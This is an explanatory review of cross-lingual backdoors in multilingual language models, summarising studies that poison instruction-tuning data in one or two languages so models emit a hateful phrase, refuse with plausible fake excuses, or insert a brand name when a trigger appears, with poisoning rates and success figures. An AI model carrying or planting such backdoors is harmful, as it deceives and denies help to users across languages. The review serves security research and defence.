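# Backdoors that cross languages in multilingual language models

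## What does it mean for a backdoor to cross languages?

A backdoor in a language model is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. Attackers usually create one by poisoning, which means placing tampered examples in the model's training data. Most research on such attacks has dealt with English. But a multilingual model uses one set of parameters for many languages, and a backdoor taught in one language can also work in languages whose data the attacker did not tamper with. This is called cross-lingual transfer.

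He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TUBA*, demonstrated a cross-language backdoor in BLOOM, an open multilingual model. They collected instructions and answers in 12 languages and tampered only with the Spanish ones. They added a short, innocuous sentence to a fifth of the Spanish instructions and replaced the matching answers with refusals in English, each with a plausible excuse. After training BLOOM on this data, they gave it ordinary Chinese requests that ended with the same sentence in Chinese, and it refused more than 20% of them. A Chinese speaker who happened to write that sentence could therefore have been refused, even though nobody had tampered with the Chinese data.

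### Basic terms

In this experiment, the attacker tampered with instruction tuning, the stage at which developers train a pretrained model on pairs of instructions and responses so that it follows requests. Spanish was the source language, the one whose data the attacker poisoned, and Chinese was an untouched language. An untouched language may have only clean data at this stage, or no data at all. BLOOM also trained on 5,000 clean Chinese examples, while He and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o on the poisoned language alone.

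*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends thinking of triggers as conditional patterns, since researchers have built them from single tokens, long passages, topics and combinations of languages.

Researchers use two numbers to measure how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. Clean accuracy is the model's performance on inputs without the trigger, which an attacker wants to keep unchanged to avoid suspicion. Studies differ in how they count successes. He et al. scored a planted brand name as a success if it occurred anywhere in the answer, but for refusals they translated the non-English answers into English and had another model judge them. In classification tasks, Li et al. count only inputs that the model labelled correctly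 beforehand and whose label differs from the attacker's target, so that the model's ordinary mistakes don't count as successes.

Clean accuracy can also fall in one language and stay steady in the others. Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025), in *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, found this when they trained Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, to rate the toxicity of sentences. After they poisoned the German data, clean accuracy in German was 59.9%, compared with 67.6% without poisoning, while accuracy in English rose slightly.

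Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BadLingual*, write the training objective as a loss on clean examples plus a loss on poisoned ones:

$$\theta_p = \arg\min_\theta \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{(x_c,y_c)\in D_c}\big[L(f(x_c;\theta),\,y_c)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(x_t,y_t)\in D_p}\big[L(f(x_t;\theta),\,y_t)\big] \Big\}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $f$ is the model and $L$ is the loss, which measures how far an output is from the desired one. $D_c$ contains clean inputs with their proper answers, and $D_p$ contains inputs with the trigger, paired with the answers the attacker wants. An attacker who only contributes data cannot change the objective but doesn't need to, because ordinary training already minimises the average loss over the mixed dataset. If a share $p$ of that dataset is poisoned, the average equals $(1-p)$ times the mean clean loss plus $p$ times the mean poisoned loss, so the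 same two terms appear with different weights. Even a small $p$ can be enough, because the trigger distinguishes poisoned examples from clean ones and the model can fit both.

When the poisoned data are all in Spanish, the training data contain no Chinese requests with a Chinese trigger. The clean Chinese examples do not contradict the backdoor, since they lack the trigger. A model could refuse every triggered Chinese request or answer every one and fit its training data equally well. Which it does depends on how it generalises.

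Developers want models to generalise across languages. Chirkova (2024), in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, tuned models on English instructions only and found that they could give helpful answers in the language of the prompt, although the answers were often weak on facts. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) traces this effect back to mBERT, an early multilingual model that carried tasks from one language to another without training on translated pairs of texts. One reason seems to be that models use some of the same internal components for different languages. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. In their 12-layer models, features in the middle layers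 tended to respond to several languages, while those in the early and late layers were more specific to one. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) adds causal evidence for grammar, since interventions on how a model processes a construction carried over from one language to another. Training on Spanish examples therefore probably changes parts of the model that also process Chinese, whether the examples teach a useful skill or a backdoor.

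### Three cases

The phrase "cross-lingual backdoor" has come to cover three different things, which Li and colleagues also keep apart in their survey.

In **transfer from source to untouched languages**, the attacker poisons one or two languages, and the backdoor also works in others. The Spanish and Chinese experiment with BLOOM is an example. Part of the danger is that an attacker can poison a language whose data few people check and still affect users of a language whose data many people check.

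**Mixed-language trigger.** A specific sequence of languages within one input activates the backdoor. In *CL-Attack*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) cut a text into segments, translated each into an assigned language, and trained the model to give a chosen answer when the languages appeared in the order Chinese, English, German. The same text in a single language, or in a different combination, should get a normal answer. No individual word reveals the trigger. Zheng and colleagues call their triggers "cross-lingual", but they state that they did not study transfer between languages. The attacker chooses the languages in advance.

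A **language-identity trigger** activates the backdoor when a person writes in a particular language, whatever they say in it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that returns biased answers to people who write in German and normal answers to people who write in English, French or Chinese. This kind of trigger lets an attacker target the speakers of one language, whereas anyone might use a trigger word by accident.

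A related kind of backdoor falls outside all three because the planted behaviour is a switch of language and the trigger is an ordinary string. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which a three-word Latin phrase switches the output from English to French.

Transfer and language-identity triggers depend on opposite abilities. A Spanish backdoor works in Chinese only if the model responds to the trigger the same way in both languages, whereas a German-only backdoor needs a response that depends only on the language. Multilingual models seem able to support both. Alongside the shared features in the middle layers, Harrasse and colleagues found a small set of features in the final layers that encode which language is in use. By altering these features, they could suppress one language and substitute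 another. Wang and colleagues rely on such differences between languages. A backdoor requires the model to tell triggered inputs from normal ones, and a model that represents German differently from English already has a basis for doing so. A mixed-language trigger requires the model to recognise both the languages and their order.

### Translated and fixed triggers

In studies of transfer, the choice of trigger affects how much a positive result proves. A translated trigger appears in the language of the test input, as when He and colleagues ended Chinese requests with a Chinese sentence. A fixed trigger is the same string of characters in every language. Beniwal and colleagues' main fixed trigger was a rare, meaningless two-letter string.

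Suppose a model has learned from English examples to give a certain label whenever a rare string occurs. If the string appears in a Spanish sentence, the model receives much the same characters as in training, and the backdoor works as long as the rest of the sentence makes no difference. The model need not connect Spanish with English. But if the trigger is a Spanish sentence translated into Chinese, the two versions share no characters, so the backdoor can work only if the model represents them similarly. Success with a translated trigger is therefore much stronger evidence that the backdoor responds to meaning than success with a fixed string.

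He and colleagues tried both a fixed English sentence and translated triggers with BLOOM, after poisoning Spanish and Indonesian data. For three of the four behaviours they planted, the fixed sentence produced an average ASR above 95% across the 12 languages, while translated triggers averaged between 58% and 75%. The fixed sentence did badly on the fourth behaviour, which was refusal in the user's own language. Only about 10% of the test inputs drew a refusal in the right language, and most of the refusals came out in Spanish or Indonesian, the two poisoned languages.

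A negative result is more informative with a fixed string than with a translated trigger. A translated trigger may have no effect in a new language simply because the model hasn't matched the translation to the original. A fixed string doesn't need to be matched to a translation, so if it works in German but has no effect in English, the model has probably tied the behaviour to the string and the language together.

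Translated triggers also vary in how much wording they share with the original. Related languages share vocabulary, so a Spanish trigger that still works when translated into Portuguese is weaker evidence of cross-language transfer than one that still works when translated into Chinese. Triggers based on a topic depend least on shared wording. He and colleagues used any request about sports as a trigger, which has no fixed wording even in the source language.

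### Poisoning rates

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker tampered with, and papers use different totals when they calculate it. The BLOOM experiments used 12 languages with 5,000 examples each, or 60,000 in all. Poisoning 20% of one language means tampering with 1,000 examples, which is 1.7% of the total, so both "20%" and "1.7%" correctly describe the same attack. If all $M$ languages contribute equally, poisoning a share $r$ of each of $k$ languages gives an overall rate of $kr/M$.

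| Experiment | Tampered examples | Share of each source language | Share of all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, BLOOM, one source language | 1,000 of 60,000 | 20% | 1.7% |
| He and colleagues, BLOOM, two source languages | 2,000 of 60,000 | 20% | 3.3% |
| He and colleagues, BLOOM, two source languages, lowest rate | 500 of 60,000 | 5% | 0.8% |
| He and colleagues, GPT-4o, one source language | 1,000 of 5,000 | 20% | 20% |
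| Beniwal and colleagues, one source language | 800 of 24,000 | 20% | 3.3% |

Beniwal and colleagues' attack and the single-language attack on BLOOM both tampered with 20% of the examples in the source language. Their overall rates differ, at 3.3% and 1.7%, because the first training set had six languages and the second had 12. Beniwal and colleagues used 800 tampered examples, which at 3.3% implies a training set of about 24,000, or 4,000 for each language, and 800 is 20% of 4,000. The GPT-4o experiment also tampered with 20% of the source-language examples, but it had no clean data from other languages to lower the overall rate.

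The difference matters to anyone who inspects the data. A random sample of 100 examples would contain one or two tampered ones on average if drawn from the whole BLOOM training set, but about 20 if drawn from the Spanish part.

### Reading a source-by-test table

Researchers usually present transfer as a grid of ASRs, with a row for each source language in which they poisoned a model and a column for each language in which they tested it. The cells below come from larger grids by Beniwal and colleagues, who used the fixed two-letter trigger and poisoned 3.3% of all training data. Gemma 7B is an instruction-tuned model from Google.

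| Model | Source language | Test: English | Test: Spanish | Test: Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | English | **99.4%** | 97.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 7B | Spanish | 98.8% | **99.8%** | 92.6% |
| Gemma 7B | Hindi | 0.4% | 1.0% | **86.6%** |
| Aya Expanse 8B | English | **51.0%** | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | Spanish | 0.6% | **62.8%** | 0.4% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | Hindi | 0.8% | 0.8% | **86.6%** |

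The bold cells form the diagonal of each model's grid, where the source and test languages are the same. They show whether the poisoning worked in the source language. A backdoor confined to one language would also produce high values there, so only the off-diagonal cells measure transfer. A low off-diagonal value is informative only if the diagonal cell in the same row is high, because otherwise the backdoor failed even in its source language.

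Averages over a whole grid mix cells where the backdoor is tested in the poisoned language with cells where it is tested in another language. Beniwal and colleagues give Aya an average ASR of about 13.5% over their full grid of six languages, but the six diagonal cells average 74.8% and the other 30 average 1.2%. Almost all of the 13.5% therefore comes from backdoors working in the language that was poisoned. An unpoisoned Aya gave the attacker's label on at most 0.2% of inputs in any language. Excluding the diagonal changes Gemma's average only from 71.6% to 66.4%. Averages over a single row should also exclude the poisoned languages. After poisoning Spanish and Indonesian to make BLOOM produce a hateful phrase, He and colleagues reported a mean ASR of 61.6% across 12 languages, which falls to 53.9% without those two.

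An average also hides differences between directions. Gemma's backdoor passed from English to Hindi in 92.6% of cases and from Hindi to English in 0.4%. A row shows how far a backdoor spreads from one source language, and a column shows how exposed one language is to poisoning in other languages.

For a language-identity trigger, the same grid has the opposite meaning. A high value off the diagonal would mean that a backdoor aimed at German speakers also affects people who write in English, who could then notice it and complain.

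## Does a backdoor taught in one or two languages work in others?

It can, but how far it spreads depends on the model and the languages. The fullest evidence comes from a study by He and colleagues, released in April 2024 as *Transferring Troubles* and published in July 2025 as *TUBA*. Poisoning one language in BLOOM's instruction data had little effect on most of the others. Poisoning two had a much wider effect, mainly on languages in BLOOM's pretraining data. In GPT-4o, poisoning just one language produced the planted behaviour in all 12 languages the researchers tested.

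### The BLOOM experiments

He and colleagues mainly used the 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM. They worked with six European languages (German, English, Spanish, French, Portuguese and Russian) and six Asian languages (Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese). The English and Chinese instructions came from a dataset generated by GPT-4, and those in the other ten languages came from a multilingual collection. Besides the 5,000 training examples in each language, they set aside 600 for development and testing.

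They planted three kinds of behaviour. The first was answering any request with a fixed hateful phrase in English. The second was refusing a reasonable request with an excuse, and they trained separate models to refuse in English and in the user's own language. The third was working a brand name into the answer. They chose Pan American Airways, a defunct airline, and also tried three other defunct companies. Most of the four names had an average attack success rate (ASR) above 50%.

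These behaviours require different things of a model. The hateful phrase is always the same few words, so the model doesn't have to compose anything. A plausible refusal has to fit the request, and a brand name has to fit into an otherwise normal answer in the user's language.

The trigger was a short remark expressing interest in the subject, translated into each test language. With two other innocuous sentences as triggers, average attack success rates generally stayed above 50%.

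When requests contained no trigger, He and colleagues found that the poisoned models performed much like one trained on clean data across four multilingual benchmarks. The largest drops were about 3.7 percentage points in Thai on XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and 3.4 points in Portuguese on XWinograd, which tests what a pronoun refers to. In several languages the poisoned models scored slightly higher. These results would have given a developer little reason to suspect anything. However, the model chooses from a fixed set of answers in all four benchmarks, so they cannot detect changes in how it writes.

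### One source language

He and colleagues first poisoned a fifth of the data in a single language. For the hateful phrase, they did this with each of the 12 languages in turn. The ASR was always at least 99.3% in the poisoned language but averaged 7.5% in the untouched ones. Across the 132 pairings of a poisoned language with an untouched one, the ASR in the untouched language was below 1% in 70 and above 50% in only five.

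The table gives part of their grid, with the source languages in bold. The last row is from a later experiment in which they poisoned two languages.

| Source | German | English | French | Portuguese | Russian | Korean | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.0% | 7.3% | 3.2% | 7.3% | 7.3% | 0.3% | 7.2% |
| Portuguese | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.2% | **100%** | 0.3% | 0.0% | 41.5% |
| Russian | 0.0% | 1.8% | 70.2% | 23.2% | **100%** | 0.0% | 6.5% |
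| Japanese | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 0.2% |
| Vietnamese | 0.0% | 49.2% | 4.5% | 85.5% | 10.5% | 5.3% | **100%** |
| Chinese | 0.0% | 74.3% | 8.0% | 31.5% | 0.3% | 20.2% | 50.3% |
| Portuguese and Vietnamese | 0.0% | 98.5% | 100% | **100%** | 100% | 20.2% | **100%** |

Family relationships between languages explain little of this pattern. Spanish and Portuguese are closely related, yet a backdoor taught in Spanish worked in Portuguese only 7.3% of the time, and one taught in Portuguese worked in Spanish 0.2% of the time. The Spanish and Portuguese versions of the trigger share no whole word, so BLOOM could not have relied on shared vocabulary. Vietnamese is unrelated to Portuguese, but a backdoor taught in Vietnamese worked in Portuguese 85.5% of the time.

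How often the backdoor transfers also depends on the direction. It passed from Russian to French in 70.2% of cases, but from French to Russian in 1.3%. It passed from Japanese to Korean in 82.2%, but from Korean to Japanese in 2.3%. These differences are hard to explain by language similarity alone, since similarity is the same in both directions.

German and Thai were the most isolated languages. BLOOM learned the backdoor perfectly in each, but the backdoor carried over to other languages in only about 0.1% of cases when taught in German and 0.2% when taught in Thai. A backdoor taught in any other language never produced the phrase in German.

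For the other behaviours, He and colleagues poisoned only English, Spanish, Portuguese, Indonesian, Vietnamese and Chinese. Across the unpoisoned languages in their grids, the ASR averages 18.0% for refusals in English, about 12% for refusals in the user's language and 2.4% for the brand name. The hateful phrase averages 9.9% with the same six source languages. Some combinations had much higher rates. For instance, when Spanish was poisoned, BLOOM answered 64.7% of triggered Chinese requests with a refusal in English.

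The brand name hardly spread to other languages. When the backdoor was taught in Vietnamese, BLOOM inserted the name into every triggered Vietnamese answer and into none in any other language. This may be because the name appeared in training only inside ordinary Vietnamese answers, so the model had no fixed reply to repeat in other languages.

### Two source languages

He and colleagues then poisoned pairs of languages, one European and one Asian, again altering a fifth of the data in each. With Portuguese and Vietnamese as sources, the hateful phrase had an average ASR of 71.3% across all 12 languages and 65.5% across the ten unpoisoned languages.

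Poisoning two languages together had a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Poisoning Portuguese alone produced the phrase in 0.2% of French tests, poisoning Vietnamese alone produced it in 4.5%, and poisoning both produced it in 100%. In Russian tests, the figures were 0.3%, 10.5% and 100%. The brand name showed the same pattern with Spanish and Indonesian. In French tests, poisoning Spanish alone gave an ASR of 3.0%, poisoning Indonesian alone gave 0.0%, and poisoning both gave 99.8%.

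The increase seems to come more from spreading the poison over two languages than from adding more of it. Poisoning two languages did double the number of tampered examples, from 1,000 to 2,000. But in another experiment they tampered with only 250 examples in Spanish and 250 in Indonesian, and the ASR for the hateful phrase still averaged more than 40% across the 12 languages. Even if the ASR was 100% in both source languages, the other ten must have averaged at least 28%. Those ten averaged only 3.1% with 1,000 tampered examples in Spanish alone, and 4.8% with 1,000 in Indonesian alone.

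A likely reason is that triggers in two languages make it harder for a model to rely on wording. If every trigger is in Spanish, the model can fit the data by reacting to the Spanish words. The Indonesian version has none of those words, so the most obvious thing the two triggers share is their meaning. A reaction to that meaning would carry over to French. The model could still have learned a separate rule for each sentence, but then the backdoor would not have spread as it did. He et al. did not test this explanation directly.

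Results varied somewhat across the nine pairs they tried. For refusals in the user's own language, every pair except English with Chinese had an average ASR above 50% across the 12 languages. Spanish with Indonesian did best on every behaviour except the hateful phrase.

With Spanish and Indonesian as sources, the hateful phrase had an average ASR of 53.9% in the ten other languages, but only Russian, at 46.8%, was close to that average. The ASR was 0.0% in German, 0.5% in Thai, 2.0% in Korean and 8.0% in Japanese. In the remaining five languages, it ranged from 92.3% in Chinese to 99.8% in Vietnamese, with English at 95.0% and French at 98.7%.

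He and colleagues attribute the low values to BLOOM's pretraining, which did not include German, Russian, Japanese, Korean or Thai. The averages below, from their Spanish and Indonesian experiments, group the untouched languages by whether BLOOM was pretrained on them.

| Planted behaviour | All 12 languages | Ten untouched languages | Five untouched languages in BLOOM's pretraining | Five untouched languages outside it |
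|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful phrase | 61.6% | 53.9% | 96.4% | 11.5% |
| Refusal in English | 74.7% | 69.7% | 99.6% | 39.8% |
| Refusal in the user's language | 57.4% | 49.0% | 85.3% | 12.7% |
| Brand name | 58.5% | 50.2% | 99.1% | 1.2% |

The sharp division for most behaviours supports their explanation, but that explanation cannot be complete. Poisoning Portuguese and Vietnamese together produced the hateful phrase in 100% of Russian tests, although BLOOM had been trained on Russian only during instruction tuning. Poisoning Japanese, which was also absent from the pretraining data, strongly affected Korean.

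The study's abstract reports ASRs above 90% in "more than 7 out of 12 languages", which slightly overstates the result for BLOOM. With either of the two pairs described here, at most seven languages were above 90%. Those seven include the two that He and colleagues poisoned, so at most five of the ten unpoisoned languages were above 90%.

All these experiments used equal amounts of data in every language, which is unusual in practice. He et al. therefore repeated the hateful-phrase attack with 25,000 examples each in English and Chinese and 5,000 in every other language. They reported no significant difference in transfer.

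### Refusing in the user's own language

A backdoor transfers better to other languages when it makes the model refuse in English than when it makes the model refuse in the user's language. After BLOOM was taught the backdoor in Spanish and Indonesian, it refused 99.2% of triggered French requests when the planted refusals were in English, but 65.5% when it had to refuse in French. The attack success rate fell from 60.2% to 21.5% in German and from 34.3% to 2.5% in Japanese.

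The training data explain much of the difference. In the English version of the attack, Spanish and Indonesian requests both led to English refusals, so the model could learn to refuse in English whenever it saw the trigger, whatever the language of the request. In the own-language version, Spanish requests led to Spanish refusals and Indonesian requests to Indonesian ones. To refuse a French request in French, BLOOM had to learn that the refusal should match the user's language, and then write one without having seen any poisoned examples in French. The training data were also consistent with a simpler response to French requests, refusing in Spanish.

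BLOOM sometimes apologised in a different language from the request. Among the failures that He and colleagues printed, triggered requests in English, French and Chinese all led to an apology in Spanish. The ASR excludes these answers because they are in the wrong language, so the published figures for this attack understate how often users would have received no help. However, a French speaker who got a reply in Spanish would probably have noticed that something was wrong.

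English as the only source language is an exception to the pattern. The two attacks then use the same kind of training data, because both pair English requests with English refusals, and they differ only in which refusals count as successes. BLOOM refused French requests in English 1.0% of the time in one experiment, and in French 39.8% of the time in the other. The clean French examples had taught it to answer French requests in French, and it seems to have done the same with refusals. The Chinese figures, 61.0% for refusals in English and 44.9% for refusals in Chinese, are harder to interpret. They add up to more than 100%, so they cannot describe a single model that gave one refusal per request. Some of the difference between the two attacks may be variation between training runs.

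### A trigger that stays in English

The fixed English trigger described earlier helps explain why translated triggers failed in some languages. Its ASR averaged above 95% across the 12 languages for three of the four attacks, which would be impossible if the ASR in any one language were below 40%. So the fixed trigger must have worked fairly well in German, Korean and Thai, where the translated trigger almost never produced the hateful phrase. BLOOM could give the planted answer after a German request, but it didn't connect the German version of the trigger with the Spanish and Indonesian ones.

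The fourth attack was meant to make the model refuse in the user's own language. The fixed trigger did this for only about 10% of test requests. He and colleagues report that translated triggers did so for over 90% of test requests, but their results for individual languages average 57.4%, so the 90% is probably the share of refusals that were in the right language. By either figure, translated triggers were much better at producing refusals that a user might accept as genuine.

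Few German speakers would end a request with an English sentence by chance, so a fixed trigger is mostly useful to an attacker who can put text into the input. Ordinary users can also set off a translated trigger by accident.

### GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o

He and colleagues also attacked two commercial models, GPT-3.5-turbo (version 0125) and GPT-4o (the August 2024 version), through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Because OpenAI's safeguards block hate speech, the researchers planted the brand name and refusals in the user's language instead. They fine-tuned each model on a single language, with a fifth of the examples poisoned, and tested it with translated triggers.

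When GPT-3.5-turbo was poisoned in French, the attack success rate for refusals was above 95% in the European languages and generally above 80% in the Asian ones, although Thai was much lower. With Chinese as the source, the average over all 12 languages was 88.7%. The rates for GPT-4o were higher, at 99.5% with French and 99.7% with Chinese. He and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on 2,000 requests from a different dataset, UltraChat, and it refused 99.9% of them after French poisoning and 98.1% after Chinese.

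The two models differed most when the source was a language that GPT-3.5-turbo handled poorly. After poisoning in Thai, GPT-3.5-turbo refused an average of 3.7% of triggered requests in the other languages, while GPT-4o refused 95.0%. With English as the source, the averages were 70.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 97.0% for GPT-4o. Both models had the same training examples, so the difference comes from the models or from how OpenAI fine-tuned them, which outsiders cannot see.

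Results for the brand name followed the same trend. When He and colleagues poisoned the Chinese data, GPT-3.5-turbo had an ASR above 60% in only five languages, four of them Asian. When they poisoned the French data, its average ASR in the Asian languages was 71.7%, compared with 94.8% for GPT-4o.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 7.5% for BLOOM, because the GPT models had already been instruction-tuned and a much larger share of their fine-tuning data was poisoned.

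The lack of clean data in other languages also means that GPT-4o may simply have become more likely to refuse anything outside French or Chinese. The benchmarks by He and colleagues don't settle this, because they cover BLOOM, not GPT-4o. But there is some evidence from their test of ONION, a filter that deletes words that look out of place in a sentence and so tends to remove triggers. After Chinese poisoning, the filter reduced refusals of Japanese requests from 97.3% to 47.7% and of English requests from 97.7% to 58.0%, so many of the refusals in these two languages depended on the trigger. It had little effect in most other languages, which could mean that it failed to remove the trigger there.

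The ASR on GPT-4o also stayed above 95% when He and colleagues paraphrased the trigger in four ways and translated each version. They concluded that the backdoor responds to meaning rather than to particular words. This is plausible, especially as the triggers were in different languages. However, all four paraphrases were also friendly remarks at the end of a request, and the clean training examples had no such remarks added, so GPT-4o might have learned to refuse any request that ended with a stray comment. Testing an unrelated comment would help to distinguish the two explanations. Either way, people could set off the backdoor by accident more easily than if it needed one exact sentence.

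### Responses in 26 languages

The study's most widely repeated result is that the attack on GPT-4o works across 26 languages, with an average attack success rate of 99%. He and colleagues wrote the request and the trigger in the language they had poisoned, French or Chinese, but asked for an answer in another language, such as Icelandic, Tamil or Swahili. They then counted how often GPT-4o refused in that other language.

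The ASR was above 98% in every language except Yoruba, where it was 95.7% after French poisoning and 88.7% after Chinese poisoning. He et al. don't explain why Yoruba was lower. GPT-4o may have had more trouble writing Yoruba, but the scoring may also have been less reliable, since it depended on a machine translation of each answer into English.

This experiment shows that GPT-4o can give a planted refusal in many languages, but the trigger was always in French or Chinese, so we can't conclude that the model recognises a trigger in all of them. Li and colleagues blur this distinction in their survey when they write that poisoning GPT-4o in one language activates the backdoor "across dozens of languages". He and colleagues tested translated triggers in 12 languages.

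### Topics and names as triggers

A sentence at the end of a request is fairly easy to find and remove, so He and colleagues also tried two less conspicuous triggers, any request about sport and any mention of Barack Obama. For the sport trigger, they took sports reports from a news dataset, had GPT-3.5-turbo write an instruction for each and translated the results. They used 1,000 examples for training and 100 for testing.

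On BLOOM, with Spanish and Indonesian as the source languages, the topic trigger worked in languages where the translated sentence had failed. It produced the hateful phrase in 78.0% of German tests, compared with 0.0% for the sentence. The ASR rose from 2.0% to 45.0% in Korean and from 0.5% to 37.5% in Thai. A sports report contains many more clues than one short remark, including names of players and teams that may look similar in several languages.

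The same topic made BLOOM refuse 80.0% of Korean requests and 59.0% of Thai requests when the refusal was in English, but only 1.5% and 4.0% when it had to be in the user's language. In these two languages, the difficulty with own-language refusals seems to lie in producing the answer more than in recognising the trigger.

For GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, He and colleagues poisoned either the French or the Chinese training data and reported nearly perfect attack success rates for both triggers. They tested the name in French, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Chinese, which use different scripts. A model that had learned only the French spelling would have missed the name in the other four languages, so this is good evidence that the backdoor was tied to the person.

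The evidence that the topic of sport acted as a trigger is less clear. The clean examples were general instructions, while the poisoned ones contained news reports, so a model could have learned to refuse any request containing a news report. Testing it on political or business news would show whether sport itself was the trigger.

Triggers of this kind have more obvious uses for an attacker than an odd sentence. For example, a model that refuses to discuss a politician would affect everyone who asks about that person, in any language.

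### Newer models

All the models that He and colleagues attacked date from 2024 or earlier. No comparable test of transfer on a model released in 2025 or 2026 has turned up. In their May 2026 survey, Li and colleagues still rely on the GPT-4o results to describe transfer between languages.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines backdoors in the GAPERON models, which are newer multilingual models with 1 billion to 24 billion parameters. Their developers deliberately included harmless triggers in the pretraining data, and these triggers switch the language of the output. The paper investigates whether the triggers use the model's existing components for handling language, which is a separate question from whether a backdoor taught in one language works in another.

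The improvement from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o suggests newer models would be at least as vulnerable, and He and colleagues argue that more capable models are generally more susceptible. Qwen2.5 was an exception in their own results, even though it beat several of the other models on public benchmarks. It kept answering in the language of the request, and neither the hateful-phrase attack nor the English-refusal attack worked on it.

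## Why do some models show strong transfer and others none?

No study has settled this question. He et al. argue that more capable models are more exposed, but several results, including some of their own, do not fit that pattern. In untouched languages, average attack success rates (ASRs) range from 0% in three small open models to more than 99% in GPT-4o. The models probably differ, but researchers also planted different behaviours, used different triggers and counted different answers as successes.

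Three sets of experiments each cover several open models:

| | He and colleagues | Beniwal and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | BLOOM (560M to 7.1B), Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B | Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Aya Expanse 8B | Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Qwen3 4B |
| Source languages | Two at once | One | One |
| Planted behaviour | Hateful phrase, refusal or brand name | A toxicity label | Brand name |
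| Trigger | Translated sentence | Fixed word | None described |
| Share of all training data poisoned | 3.3% | 2.5% to 4.2% | 3.3% |

### Model size and model family

He et al. attacked four sizes of BLOOM by poisoning a fifth of the Spanish and a fifth of the Indonesian data. The attack success rate rose with model size. For refusals in the user's own language, the average rate was almost twice as high in the largest model as in the smallest.

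Those averages cover 12 languages, including the two poisoned ones, so they may understate how much transfer increased. The largest model averaged 57.4% on this attack, which puts the smallest at about 30%. If the smallest model refused nearly every triggered request in Spanish and Indonesian, those two languages accounted for almost 17 points of its average, and the other ten averaged about 16%. In the largest model, the same ten averaged 49.0%.

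However, a model with 560 million parameters also writes less well. It may recognise the trigger in French but still fail to compose a refusal in French. The experiment does not separate these two abilities.

The researchers also attacked Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, which were all trained mainly on English. Gemma's average ASR was 95% in three of the four attacks. Even if its ASR was 100% in both source languages, it must have averaged at least 94% in the ten untouched languages. BLOOM's averages for the four attacks ranged from 57.4% to 74.7%. A model can therefore be highly vulnerable without BLOOM's broad multilingual pretraining.

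Llama 3 seemed to resist the attack. Its average ASR across 12 languages was below 12% for both the hateful phrase and refusals in English, and He and colleagues report that the attack had little effect even in Spanish and Indonesian, the poisoned languages. The low average is therefore not specifically a failure of transfer.

He and colleagues read Llama 3's answers and found that it often produced hateful replies and refusals in the user's language, but the scoring for these two attacks accepted only English. Counting answers in either language raised Llama 3's ASR substantially, although it still trailed the other models. Part of its apparent resistance was therefore a result of the scoring rule, and the same could be true of any model that tends to answer in the user's language. Llama 3's use of the user's language is odd because the poisoned examples paired Spanish and Indonesian requests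 with English answers, and the researchers do not explain it.

### Toxicity labels in six languages

Beniwal and colleagues trained models to sort sentences into four levels of toxicity. They added a trigger to neutral sentences in one language at a time and changed the label to a toxic one. The languages were English, German, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, all of which the three models officially support.

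Transfer should be fairly easy in this design. The trigger is a fixed string, and the planted answer is a single label, so the model does not have to write anything in the user's language.

When 3.3% of all data was poisoned, the study's average ASRs were 71.6% for Gemma, 18.4% for Llama 3.1 and 13.5% for Aya, but these include the source languages. The table's main figures exclude those languages, whose averages are in brackets. The table also covers the study's other poisoning rates and a second trigger, the word "Google".

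| Trigger | Share of all data poisoned | Gemma 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-letter string | 2.5% | 57.8% (96.0%) | 4.0% (22.8%) | 2.3% (73.4%) |
| Two-letter string | 3.3% | 66.4% (97.5%) | 10.9% (55.6%) | 1.2% (74.8%) |
| Two-letter string | 4.2% | 13.8% (89.2%) | 8.6% (88.0%) | 0.9% (74.6%) |
| "Google" | 4.2% | 14.5% (98.9%) | 15.0% (92.2%) | 0.8% (76.3%) |

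Gemma's large lead disappears in the last two rows. With the two-letter string, raising the poisoned share of all data from 3.3% to 4.2% cut its average transfer from 66.4% to 13.8%. Most of the drop came from a few source languages. A backdoor taught in English transferred to the other five languages 94.4% of the time at the lower rate and 1.5% at the higher one. Average transfer from Portuguese changed little, from 62.7% to 69.7%.

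It is hard to see why extra poison in English would have this effect, so the difference may just be variation between training runs. Beniwal and colleagues searched over several learning rates, training lengths and adapter sizes, but they don't report which settings produced which result, and they give one figure per cell without repeat runs. Gemma's accuracy is another sign of unstable training. The unpoisoned model averaged only 59.4% across the six languages, while the versions with 3.3% of their data poisoned averaged 75.7%, and poisoning is unlikely to have made Gemma a better classifier.

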